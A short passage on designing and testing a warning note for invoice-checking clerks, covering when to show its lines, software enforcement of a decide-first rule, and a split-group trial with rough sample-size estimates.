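The clerk should see the note before starting, and should see its line about part numbers again beside each risky invoice. Showing that line beside every invoice would probably teach the clerk to ignore it. The software should enforce the rule about deciding first, so that the clerk follows it even after forgetting the note.

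The evidence for each line of the note comes from a different task, and nobody has tested the lines together. The company could give the note to half its clerks and a general warning to the other half, then have both groups review the same old invoices. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in errors caught from 60 to 75 per cent, each group would need to review invoices containing about 150 errors in total, or 15 for each of ten clerks, and more if clerks differ a lot in skill. The company would also need to count the correct invoices each group holds, because a note that only made clerks more suspicious would increase those as well as the errors caught.
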